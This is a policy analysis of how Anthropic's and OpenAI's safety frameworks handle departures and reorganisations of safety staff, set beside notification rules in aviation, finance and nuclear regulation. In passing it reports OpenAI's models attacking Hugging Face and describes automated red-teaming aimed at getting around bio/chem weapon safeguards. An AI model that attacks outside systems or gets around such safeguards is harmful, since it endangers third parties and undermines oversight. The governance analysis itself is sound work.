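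An internal change can't bring that assessment forward. Anthropic promises to publish an extra analysis between reports in only two situations, both concerning a model:

- it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public;
- it determines that a model it uses internally could pose risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models it has analysed, in which case it has 30 days.

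A worse result also doesn't commit the company to a particular response. According to Williams and Freund, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current policy says the company "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes in its practices don't significantly increase risk. If a safeguard lapsed for only a few months, the company would have to include the lapse in a report, but it would not have promised to make a strong attempt to offset it.

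Anthropic makes a firmer commitment on chemical and biological weapons. It says it will keep its present protections against helping people with basic technical training make such weapons, or replace those protections with ones at least as robust. The protections include threat intelligence and red-teaming, in which people or machines attack the company's safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic would seem to break this promise if it closed its threat intelligence operation without replacing it. A footnote weakens this point by stating that the passage only summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds no separate plans.

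Red-teaming also shows why headcount alone would be a poor trigger. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had used an automated system to meet a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). A company with such a system could lose several red-teamers and still test its safeguards better than it did a year earlier.

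### Reviewers and employees who might notice

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer could discover that Anthropic issued a Risk Report while the officer's post was vacant. But the review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the officer oversaw the allocation of resources without asking whether the testing team was big enough. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the findings.

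Since version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the more flexible power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewer. If its members heard that a safety team had collapsed, they could have an outsider check whether the company's conclusions still made sense. They might not hear of it, however, because the company promises to brief them regularly on model training, tests, mitigations and risk analyses, but not on staffing.

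Anthropic's employees are a more likely source. They can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. A report about the officer's conduct must go to at least one board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, and the company must promptly notify it of any that prove correct and involve a material safety risk. In those cases Anthropic "may" also tell the public.

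An employee could use this channel to report a long vacancy as a failure to maintain the position. A shrinking team would be harder to report, because the employee would have to show that resources were no longer "sufficient". In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that lets staff make informal inquiries about possible violations (Anthropic, 2026). That may help someone who can see that a team is struggling but doesn't know whether this breaks a rule.

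Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. A departing officer can therefore explain a resignation publicly, even though the company has no duty to announce it. This depends on the officer wanting to talk, and people leave safety jobs for many reasons they would rather keep private.

### Changes to the policy and the separate compliance framework

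Anthropic's rule for amending its policy is stricter than either state law's rule for frameworks, because it has no materiality test and does not allow a 30-day delay before publication. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

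Anthropic would therefore have to announce publicly, by the date of the change, that it was removing the officer's power to approve releases. It has already published smaller governance changes this way, including the Trust's new power to request reviews. But having to publish changes has not stopped Anthropic from revising the policy often. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

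Anthropic's policy doesn't name the officer, so appointing a new one doesn't require a new version of the policy. Anthropic also keeps a public log of updates, which is detailed enough to record that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days late. As of the end of May 2026, the log had no entry on who held the officer's post.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is also voluntary. Anthropic published its separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In announcing the framework, Anthropic said the policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. It also praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

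That is true of commitments in the compliance framework, but it is true of the Responsible Scaling Officer only if the framework repeats the promise to have one. The announcement describes how the framework covers tests, safeguards, the security of model weights and incidents, but doesn't mention the officer. SB 53 could still apply to the voluntary documents through its ban on materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk, which isn't limited to the framework. A Risk Report that described a safeguard after its operators had left could fall under that ban.

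### OpenAI's frameworks and its Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI also has two documents: its Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, 2026, and its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including in ways that go beyond what the law requires.

In the newer document, OpenAI assigns responsibility to companies, not individuals, so this part of the framework stays accurate however many executives leave. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes.

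OpenAI's framework mentions individual job titles mainly in its rules for updates. The Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may each propose an update. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. It presents material updates "for oversight" to the Irish company's board and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI publishes these updates, with reasons, within 30 days. The framework doesn't say that either board has to approve them.

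OpenAI's legal department has a similar role in deciding when to review the whole framework. The company promises a review at least every 12 months, and also one based on factors the department considers, such as new laws, more capable models, better safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The list isn't exhaustive, but its examples don't include staff losses. Lawyers may be among the last to hear that a testing team can't finish its work, though they are well placed to notice a new regulation. Anthropic gives the equivalent judgement to an officer whose job includes overseeing the team's resources.

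OpenAI repeats the EU Code's test for when to update a model's risk assessment, and the examples it gives all concern models or incidents. OpenAI also describes one exception to the six-monthly update more broadly than the Code does. It requires only that the model's capabilities haven't materially changed and leaves out affordances, which a cut in human oversight might arguably change.

A reorganisation could make a few of the framework's statements about people false. OpenAI says that it maintains teams to investigate incidents, can respond to security incidents around the clock, and includes human review in its monitoring after a model's launch. If it dismissed all its reviewers, it would have to correct the text or risk breaching it. But none of these statements gives a number of staff, so OpenAI could cut the teams heavily and the statements would still be true.

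The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's main internal safety committee, is made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the group responsible for overseeing the framework and recommending safeguards. The group reviews whether a model's safeguards reduce severe risks enough. It can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

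Changes to this arrangement might not count as changes to OpenAI's legal framework. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions the group but refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI decides on releases. If OpenAI rewrote that appendix, it could say it hadn't modified the document it publishes under SB 53. California's Attorney General could answer that the appendix is effectively part of the framework, because OpenAI refers readers to it for information about governance and says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". No court has considered the point, but the second argument seems better, because otherwise a company could move its governance rules into another document and change them without publishing anything.

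The question may soon matter in practice. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It was still applying that framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model as having reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The head of preparedness is among those who can propose changes to the legal framework, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

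### How the two policies compare

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 28, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Named role | Responsible Scaling Officer | No single officer; two subsidiaries are responsible |
| Who appoints and removes the officer | Not stated | Not applicable |
| Notice of a change in the role | None promised | None promised |
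| Staffing commitment | The officer oversees "sufficient resources"; no minimum for safety staff | Maintains incident response teams; no minimum |
| Trigger for reassessment | Every three to six months; extra analysis for more capable or riskier models | Every 12 months; factors the legal department considers; reasonable grounds to doubt a model's risk assessment under the EU Code |
| What outsiders learn | Every policy change, by its effective date; noteworthy changes in mitigation practices, in the next Risk Report | Material changes to the framework, within 30 days |

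Other large developers have their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (then in version 3.0), Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. Of these five developers, only Meta has not agreed, through the EU Code, to give the AI Office new versions of its framework.

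A document's title doesn't show whether it is the framework a company must follow under SB 53. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks have the same name, while Anthropic's best-known policy isn't its legal framework. A company may also have promised more than the law requires, such as notice when an officer leaves.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently begun to let outsiders work inside their companies, which could reveal internal changes even if the developers have no duty to report them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with some. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot.

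An evaluator who worked beside a testing team for months would probably notice if half of it left. OpenAI's protocols cover discussions with employees and the publication of findings, so an evaluator may be able to ask and write about the departures. But the evaluators' task at OpenAI is to assess how well its models are aligned and its safeguards and monitoring work, so they might treat a staffing problem either as relevant background or as outside their task. The arrangements are also newer than both policies in the table, neither of which includes a commitment to continue them.

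### The four example changes

The two policies give different results mainly because Anthropic relies on one officer, while OpenAI spreads responsibility widely. One can imagine the invented developer adopting each policy word for word.

Change A, the four-month vacancy, causes more trouble under Anthropic's policy than under OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months, so at least one will usually fall due while the post is empty, and the policy requires the officer to approve it. The company can publish without that approval, miss the deadline or appoint someone temporarily. It can't easily amend the rule, because the officer is supposed to help propose amendments. A temporary appointment solves these problems and requires no announcement. The next report would have to mention the departure only if it led to a noteworthy change in mitigation practices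 or was material to the risk analysis. Under OpenAI's framework, work can continue after one executive leaves, because several other people can propose updates and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI can therefore carry on more easily, but outsiders are less likely to notice the vacancy.

Change B reduces the testing team from 40 people to 22 over six months. Under its policy, Anthropic would publish one or two Risk Reports in that time. The officer would have to consider whether resources were still sufficient, and any report would have to rely on the tests that the remaining staff could complete. A careful reader might notice fewer or shallower tests. Anthropic would have to mention the cuts only if they were material to its analysis, which would depend partly on how much testing it had automated. OpenAI's framework promises "scalable evaluations" before each release, and a smaller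 team might well be able to run them. OpenAI could reasonably say that everything in the framework was still true, and the next yearly review might not consider the size of the team.

Change C, in which a safety committee loses its veto, doesn't exactly fit either company's policies. Anthropic's policy mentions no such committee and gives the power to approve releases to the officer and the chief executive. If Anthropic took that power away from the officer, it would have to publish the amendment by the day the amendment took effect. If it had a separate committee with a veto, it could abolish the veto without amending the policy. OpenAI's policies make the committee advisory, so it has no veto to lose. Leaders could begin to ignore its recommendations without amending those policies.

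For change D, renaming the team has no effect under Anthropic's policy, which refers only to "internal subject matter experts". OpenAI's framework would need a correction if the new name changed the title of the head of preparedness or safety systems, but the company could treat the correction as immaterial and publish nothing. Neither policy specifies whom the testers report to, so moving them under the head of product requires no amendment. Anthropic's policy would also allow the head of product to become the Responsible Scaling Officer. The same person would then run the business that has an interest in releasing a model, oversee the testing team's resources, and share the final decision with the chief executive.

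## What developers disclosed when safety staff left or were reorganised

In five well-documented cases at OpenAI since 2025, the public learned of an internal change from journalists or from the person leaving. In a sixth case, at Anthropic in 2024, the company announced the change itself.

| Case | Internal change | How the public learned | Delay | Was the framework amended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
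| Anthropic, October 2024 | New Responsible Scaling Officer | Company announcement | None apparent | Yes, the same day, for other reasons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Head of preparedness steps down | His LinkedIn post | About three weeks | Yes, a day after his post |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Mission alignment team closes | Press report | Some weeks | No amendment reported |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Head of safety systems leaves; safety teams move under a research executive | Press report of a staff memo | None; the report came before he left | No amendment reported |
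| OpenAI, late July 2026 | Preparedness work divided among other teams | Press report | About two weeks | A rewrite was under way after a security breach |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Lead author of safety reports resigns | Press report and his own essay | Unclear | No amendment reported |

Neither company is known to have said that it reopened a risk assessment because of any of these changes. Either may have done so without telling the public. OpenAI could also have sent the AI Office a new framework after any of the 2026 changes, and outsiders would not have seen it.

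The six cases here were all publicised, so they can't show how often safety staff leave or how many changes stay hidden. Practice may differ at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

The law also changed between the cases. SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models came into effect after the first two cases. By February 2026 SB 53 was in force and OpenAI had signed the Code, though the AI Office did not gain its enforcement powers until August 2. New York's RAISE Act applied to none of the six cases.

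### Anthropic names a new Responsible Scaling Officer

On October 15, 2024, Anthropic said that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would replace Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. It disclosed the change near the end of *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a post about version 2.0 of the policy. McCandlish had held the role for a year and would focus on his work as chief technology officer. Anthropic was also creating the position of head of responsible scaling to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy.

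A reader could therefore learn who had left the role, who had replaced him, and that there was no vacancy. No law required Anthropic to publish this, and its current policy doesn't promise it. New York would learn less from a new disclosure statement.

Anthropic amended its framework the same day, but attributed the changes to a year's experience with the old version, not to the change of officer. The post also described a first review of how well the company had followed its policy, which covered late tests and similar lapses. Anthropic didn't connect that review with the handover either.

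This change was easy to announce because both men were co-founders, both stayed at the company, and the successor was ready. An officer resigning in a dispute and leaving the post empty would test Anthropic's openness much better, but no such case is known.

Readers would look for a record of the appointment in Anthropic's log of policy updates, but the entry for October 15, 2024 doesn't mention the new officer. The lack of any later entry about the post is therefore only weak evidence that Kaplan still holds it.

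If the EU Code had applied, the appointment could have put Anthropic's presumption of compliance in doubt, because a chief science officer may also run research. If Anthropic relied on the presumption, it would have had to make his actual duties clear to the AI Office.

### OpenAI's heads of preparedness

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, and it lost two leaders in under a year without a public announcement. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning, which the public learned from The Information. (The same year OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, whose leaders left.)

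Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced his departure from the role on LinkedIn in April 2025. He wrote that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the post, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the next version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved in some capacity. The company had recently brought all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group and divided preparedness work among several teams.

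OpenAI published the new framework the next day, shortly after Obsolete asked for comment. The timing doesn't show that the inquiry caused the publication, because a company can't write such a document in a few hours. The new version gave more detail about how the Safety Advisory Group makes decisions but didn't name its members. The spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months.

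The new arrangements had therefore been operating for some time before OpenAI described them publicly. The Code and SB 53 would allow a similar delay, because neither deadline starts when people change jobs. If both had been in force, OpenAI would have had to give the AI Office a changelog and publish a justification for the new framework, but neither document would have had to mention Candela.

Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The group's leaders serve one-year terms, so she may already have handed over the chair, but a reader of the 2025 framework would have had no way to check.

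OpenAI has announced some governance changes itself. In September 2024 it said that Zico Kolter, a board member and Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair the board's Safety and Security Committee and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was no longer a member. When Obsolete later asked why Altman had left the committee, a spokesperson declined to comment.

### Three reorganisations in 2026

Altman also announced OpenAI's new mission alignment team, in September 2024. The public learned of its closure from Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which reported that OpenAI had moved the seven members to other teams "in recent weeks". OpenAI then confirmed the closure to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned that July.

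SB 53 was in force by then, but it probably required nothing more. The team's task was to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so closing it was unlikely to make a safety framework inaccurate. Closing a team with "alignment" in its name does not necessarily reduce safety capacity.

The July reorganisation affected safety work much more directly. On July 10 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving OpenAI. His work had included the tests for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the staff memo behind the report. In the memo, chief research officer Mark Chen said that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, while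 the company looked for a permanent successor. According to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*, Chen told Wired that the change was due to the demands on safety work.

This combines example changes A and D, since an important safety executive leaves and the safety teams come under an executive with other goals. OpenAI limited the first problem by immediately naming an interim head. An interim head can propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, as Heidecke could, so OpenAI had no obvious reason to amend the public text.

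The new reporting line might have mattered more under the Code. If the full European framework made Heidecke's post responsible for monitoring systemic risk, Jain could take over that responsibility without making the framework inaccurate. If it passed to Glaese, who also oversees research, OpenAI would have lost any presumption of compliance that rested on the separation and would have had to update the framework. Only OpenAI and the AI Office can know which happened, if either did.

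OpenAI was more forthcoming about a departure that the trade newspaper Digitimes covered the same week. The company said that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave on July 24 (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). This gave the public about two weeks' notice, which none of the four instruments would have required.

The third reorganisation is the most disputed. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin thought the important loss was having a single team that saw all the risks together.

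OpenAI told The Next Web that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the restructuring as a way to integrate research, safety and security more deeply with model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

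The two accounts mostly agree on the facts. Both describe specialists in separate teams handling separate risks, but they differ on whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. OpenAI responded to Constantin's concern by saying that Jain sees all the risks together. That is a reasonable answer if she has the time and staff to compare them, but OpenAI didn't say whether she does. The spokesperson also called her "our head of safety", without "interim", and didn't say whether the company had filled Heidecke's post or given her a different one.

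The Code might have required a new framework here if the full text assigned the work to the preparedness team. SB 53 would have required less of OpenAI. Even if the company had abolished the post of head of preparedness, removing that title from its public framework would probably not have been a material modification.

A reassessment may have been due that summer even without the reorganisation, because the Hugging Face attack was a much clearer ground for one under the Code. Reports also link OpenAI's August rewrite of its Preparedness Framework to the attack. Even if OpenAI reviewed everything, outsiders can't tell whether it considered if staff would assess the next model as well under the new structure as they had under the old one.

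### Employees who announced their own resignations

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. The public learned of his resignation in early October 2026, first through Business Insider and then through his essay in The Atlantic on October 3. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and thought the problem was its culture, not a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Press accounts don't mention a successor or the date he stopped work.

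His departure alone probably triggered no duty. SB 53 requires a report when a company releases a new model, regardless of who writes the report, and OpenAI's framework doesn't name its authors. His criticism could matter more. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that OpenAI improves its safeguards by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as models become more capable.

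If he is right, OpenAI's general method is inadequate, which would be a reason under the Code to review the framework. He gave much less reason to reopen the assessment of any one model, because the quoted passages don't claim that a particular test was wrong. OpenAI could also answer that his essay gave it no new grounds for a review because it already knew of these weaknesses and was fixing them, but it would then be judging a criticism of its own judgement.

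*The State of AI* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. That forecast is about AI in general and gives a regulator little to check about how Anthropic staffs its safety work. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had resigned publicly within about a week of each other in February of that year. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, announced in a New York Times essay that she was leaving OpenAI.

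These employees wanted an audience, but someone who leaves for family reasons or a better salary has no reason to write an essay, even though the testing team loses just as much experience. Public resignations are therefore better evidence of disagreement than of lost capacity. Employees may also know less than outsiders assume. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety work was so divided that "I could never really tell what we had promised". This is one anonymous person's account, but it suggests that even insiders can struggle to recognise a broken commitment.

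### Would a legal duty have been faster than the press?

In 2026 the press often reported internal changes sooner than the law would have required developers to disclose them. Wired reported Heidecke's departure before he left, and the Financial Times reported on the preparedness team within about two weeks. Under SB 53, a company that has modified its framework has 30 days to publish the new text.

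Press reports were less reliable on detail. Constantin's article first appeared without OpenAI's account, which The Next Web later acknowledged it should have sought. A short official notice listing who was responsible for each risk before and after the change would have settled most of the argument about the preparedness team. Every company covered by the duty would also have had to file such notices, whereas reporters have had special reasons to watch OpenAI because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

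Almost all the publicised changes involve someone leaving or a team moving. None is like change C, in which a committee loses its veto but everybody keeps their job. The closest is OpenAI's decision in early 2025 to bring safety governance under one advisory group. Its spokesperson described that decision when a journalist asked why someone had changed jobs.

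## Whether such duties intrude too far, and how aviation, finance and nuclear regulators write them

Journalists have uncovered many internal changes at frontier developers without a reporting law, so a legal duty to report such changes needs its own justification. Developers also have serious reasons not to want to tell a regulator how they run their companies. Other industries have had such duties for decades. A US airline must notify its regulator within 10 days if its director of safety leaves, and a British nuclear operator must assess how a reorganisation would affect safety before carrying it out.

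### The case for a duty

The argument for a duty has four premises:

- A developer's case that its models are acceptably safe relies partly on particular people and powers.
- Losing them can weaken that case.
- Outsiders can't see the loss in time to respond.
- A notice would let somebody do something useful.

A safety case relies on people most when it rests on safeguards that staff operate, and least when tests show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", because a widely used system needs continuous monitoring. Automation weakens the claim that safety depends on the staff who do routine testing, but weakens it much less for those who decide what to do about the results.

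The best evidence that organisational change can damage safety comes from older industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that years of cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence had weakened the system for keeping aircraft airworthy. The Nimrod case does not show that such changes are usually dangerous, and no inquiry as deep as Haddon-Cave's has examined a frontier AI developer.

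Outsiders can see some changes in time much more easily than others. Reporters learned that OpenAI's head of safety systems was leaving before he left, so a notice would not have revealed it much sooner. Changes in powers and gradual losses of staff are much harder to see. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that "secretly or opaquely abolishes a core internal governance mechanism", which a rule about models would not address.

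The weakest premise behind such duties is that a notice would be useful. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that frontier AI poses real risks but says existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A US regulator that learned a developer's testing team was depleted might therefore have no standard for judging whether the team was still adequate. It could still ask whether the company can keep the promises in its safety framework, which the state laws enforce. The EU's AI Office could go further and demand documents.

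A duty might also help before anyone reads the notice, because someone in the company would have to decide whether the change mattered and put their name to that decision. This effect is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in AI. Together, the four premises support a duty covering the people and powers that a developer's safety case relies on, but not every reorganisation.

### Regulating developers or their models

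The case for a duty is part of a wider debate about whether AI law should focus on models or on the companies that make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for focusing on companies. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. By contrast, a manufacturer's actions seldom make a medicine riskier once it has left the factory. Regulators therefore approve medicines one by one but supervise banks as institutions.

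They also object to using training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which developers a law covers. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly links the appeal of such thresholds to a period when a model's abilities depended mainly on scale. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, though the figure is only an illustration.

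The case for model-based thresholds is mostly practical. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that compute is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Governance is much harder to measure. Two companies could have identical organisation charts even though the chief executive of one overrules the safety committee every month. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that a verification problem makes enforcing rules at the AI frontier fundamentally different from enforcing them for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. If he is right, a regulator would struggle to check what a company reports about its committees.

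Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two other objections. They think courts could use existing doctrines to handle the first, that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. The second is that dangerous abilities might spread to developers far behind the frontier, whom the law would not cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

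Much of this debate can be set aside for internal changes, because which companies a law covers is a separate question from what they must report. A law can use compute to determine which companies it covers even if the reports are about people. Both state laws already combine a compute threshold with a duty to describe governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a similar hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

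Their paper therefore only partly supports a notification duty. They mention, without endorsing it, a possible requirement to have a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and say it is "not obvious how, if at all" to regulate governance procedures. The disclosures they sketch for the periods between reports would cover decisions that could make AI more capable or more dangerous, not departures.

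### How four regulators write the duty

| | US airlines | Listed US companies | UK banks | UK nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change or vacancy in a required post | The departure of a director or certain officers | An appointment to a senior management role, or a significant change in its responsibilities | A change in structure or resources that may affect safety |
| Recipient | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The public, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Financial regulators | Office for Nuclear Regulation, where the site's procedures require it |
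| Timing | Within 10 days | Within four business days | Before an appointment | Before the change |
| Can the regulator stop the change? | Not under the notice rule | No | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes |

The US airline rule is the simplest. eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* requires an airline to have qualified people working full-time as director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector, or in equivalent positions. The airline must set out their duties and authority in its manual, list their names, and notify the FAA within 10 days of any change or vacancy. The rule has no materiality test, so the airline doesn't have to judge whether a change is important enough to report.

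The FAA can approve fewer or different posts if an airline shows that it can still operate with the highest degree of safety. Smaller commuter and charter operators have the same 10-day deadline but fewer required posts. The deadline meant that the FAA would know about a vacancy within days, but at one time, according to an FAA notice to its inspectors, neither the regulations nor the agency's guidance limited how long a required post could stay empty.

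**Listed companies.** US companies use Form 8-K to announce important events to investors. Item 5.02 of the form covers departures of directors and named executive officers (Weil, *Form 8-K Triggering Events*, 2025). The named officers are generally the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other best-paid executives. The item originally covered only directors and certain top posts, such as president and principal financial officer, but in 2006 the SEC extended it to every named officer (Posner, *Reminder*).

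This duty now applies to Anthropic, whose shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). It probably wouldn't cover the company's Responsible Scaling Officer through that role alone, because pay decides most of the list and a safety officer could easily fall outside the top five. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives pay figures for Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Krishna Rao but doesn't mention a safety officer, though this is only weak evidence of who is on the full list.

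Even if an officer is on the list, the company might not have to report that he has given up a safety role. Under SEC guidance, the duty applies when an officer leaves the position given in the company's latest filing on executive pay. If Anthropic listed someone as chief science officer and he gave up only the Responsible Scaling Officer role, the company would have nothing to file. Anthropic's 2024 handover was like this, as Sam McCandlish gave up the safety role but remained chief technology officer.

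The duty in Item 5.02 covers Anthropic's board, including the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026). The trustees aren't directors, so a change of trustee wouldn't trigger it.

An SEC proposal from May 2026 may also shorten the list by letting newly listed companies of any size name three executives instead of five for at least five years, as Morrison & Foerster explain. According to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*, the three would be the chief executive and the two best-paid other executives. At developers that belong to larger groups, such as Google DeepMind, a head of safety is even less likely to be among the parent company's named officers.

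Item 5.02 is narrow, but some of its details are well designed. A company must report a resignation once the officer gives notice, even orally, but not while the two sides are still discussing it. The SEC counts taking away an officer's duties as a termination even if she keeps her job and title, so a company can't avoid filing by leaving her in an empty role.

British financial regulators go much further. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, a firm needs approval before it appoints a senior manager, such as a chief executive or chief risk officer. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm must send the regulator a new one if those responsibilities change significantly. It must also report a senior manager's departure, normally within seven business days.

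The evidence on the regime is mixed. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, though firms may not be candid with their own regulator. Firms have also long complained about slow approvals. The law gave regulators up to three months to decide, but a firm could cover an unexpected absence without approval for only 12 weeks.

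In July 2025 the Treasury set a goal of halving the regime's burden. It proposed a two-month limit for decisions and fewer posts that need advance approval. The regulators proposed giving firms 12 weeks to submit an application, instead of 12 weeks to obtain approval, and planned their first round of changes for 2026. The complaints were mainly about paperwork and waiting for permission, and none of these proposals would abolish the duty to say who is responsible for what.

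**Nuclear sites.** Licence Condition 36, part of every British nuclear site licence, comes closest to covering all four example changes. The operator must maintain adequate financial and human resources, and must control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. It must classify each proposed change by its importance for safety and document why the change is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator may not then resume it without the Office's consent.

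Operators also keep a "nuclear baseline", a record of the structure, staff and skills they need to run the site safely. They can compare a proposed cut with this baseline instead of deciding from scratch whether 22 people are enough. They also grade changes by significance, so a trivial reorganisation needs little analysis, while the loss of a critical team may need independent review and a submission to the regulator.

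### Interference with management

Critics could fairly argue that any duty to report changes will become a duty to ask permission. A company that wants a regulator's goodwill might appoint the candidate officials would prefer, or leave a badly designed team alone to avoid awkward questions. After an accident, every reported change would look like a warning that officials had ignored, which would give them reason to discourage future changes. Officials would then be shaping companies they understand less well than the managers do.

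Requiring notice only after a change answers much of this objection, because the company has already made its decision. Neither the airline rule nor Item 5.02 gives a regulator a say in who gets the job. The British banking reforms also suggest that lawmakers can ease the burden of approval while keeping it clear who is responsible for what. But however the duty is worded, it can't rule out informal pressure from the government, especially on a company that needs its contracts or cooperation.

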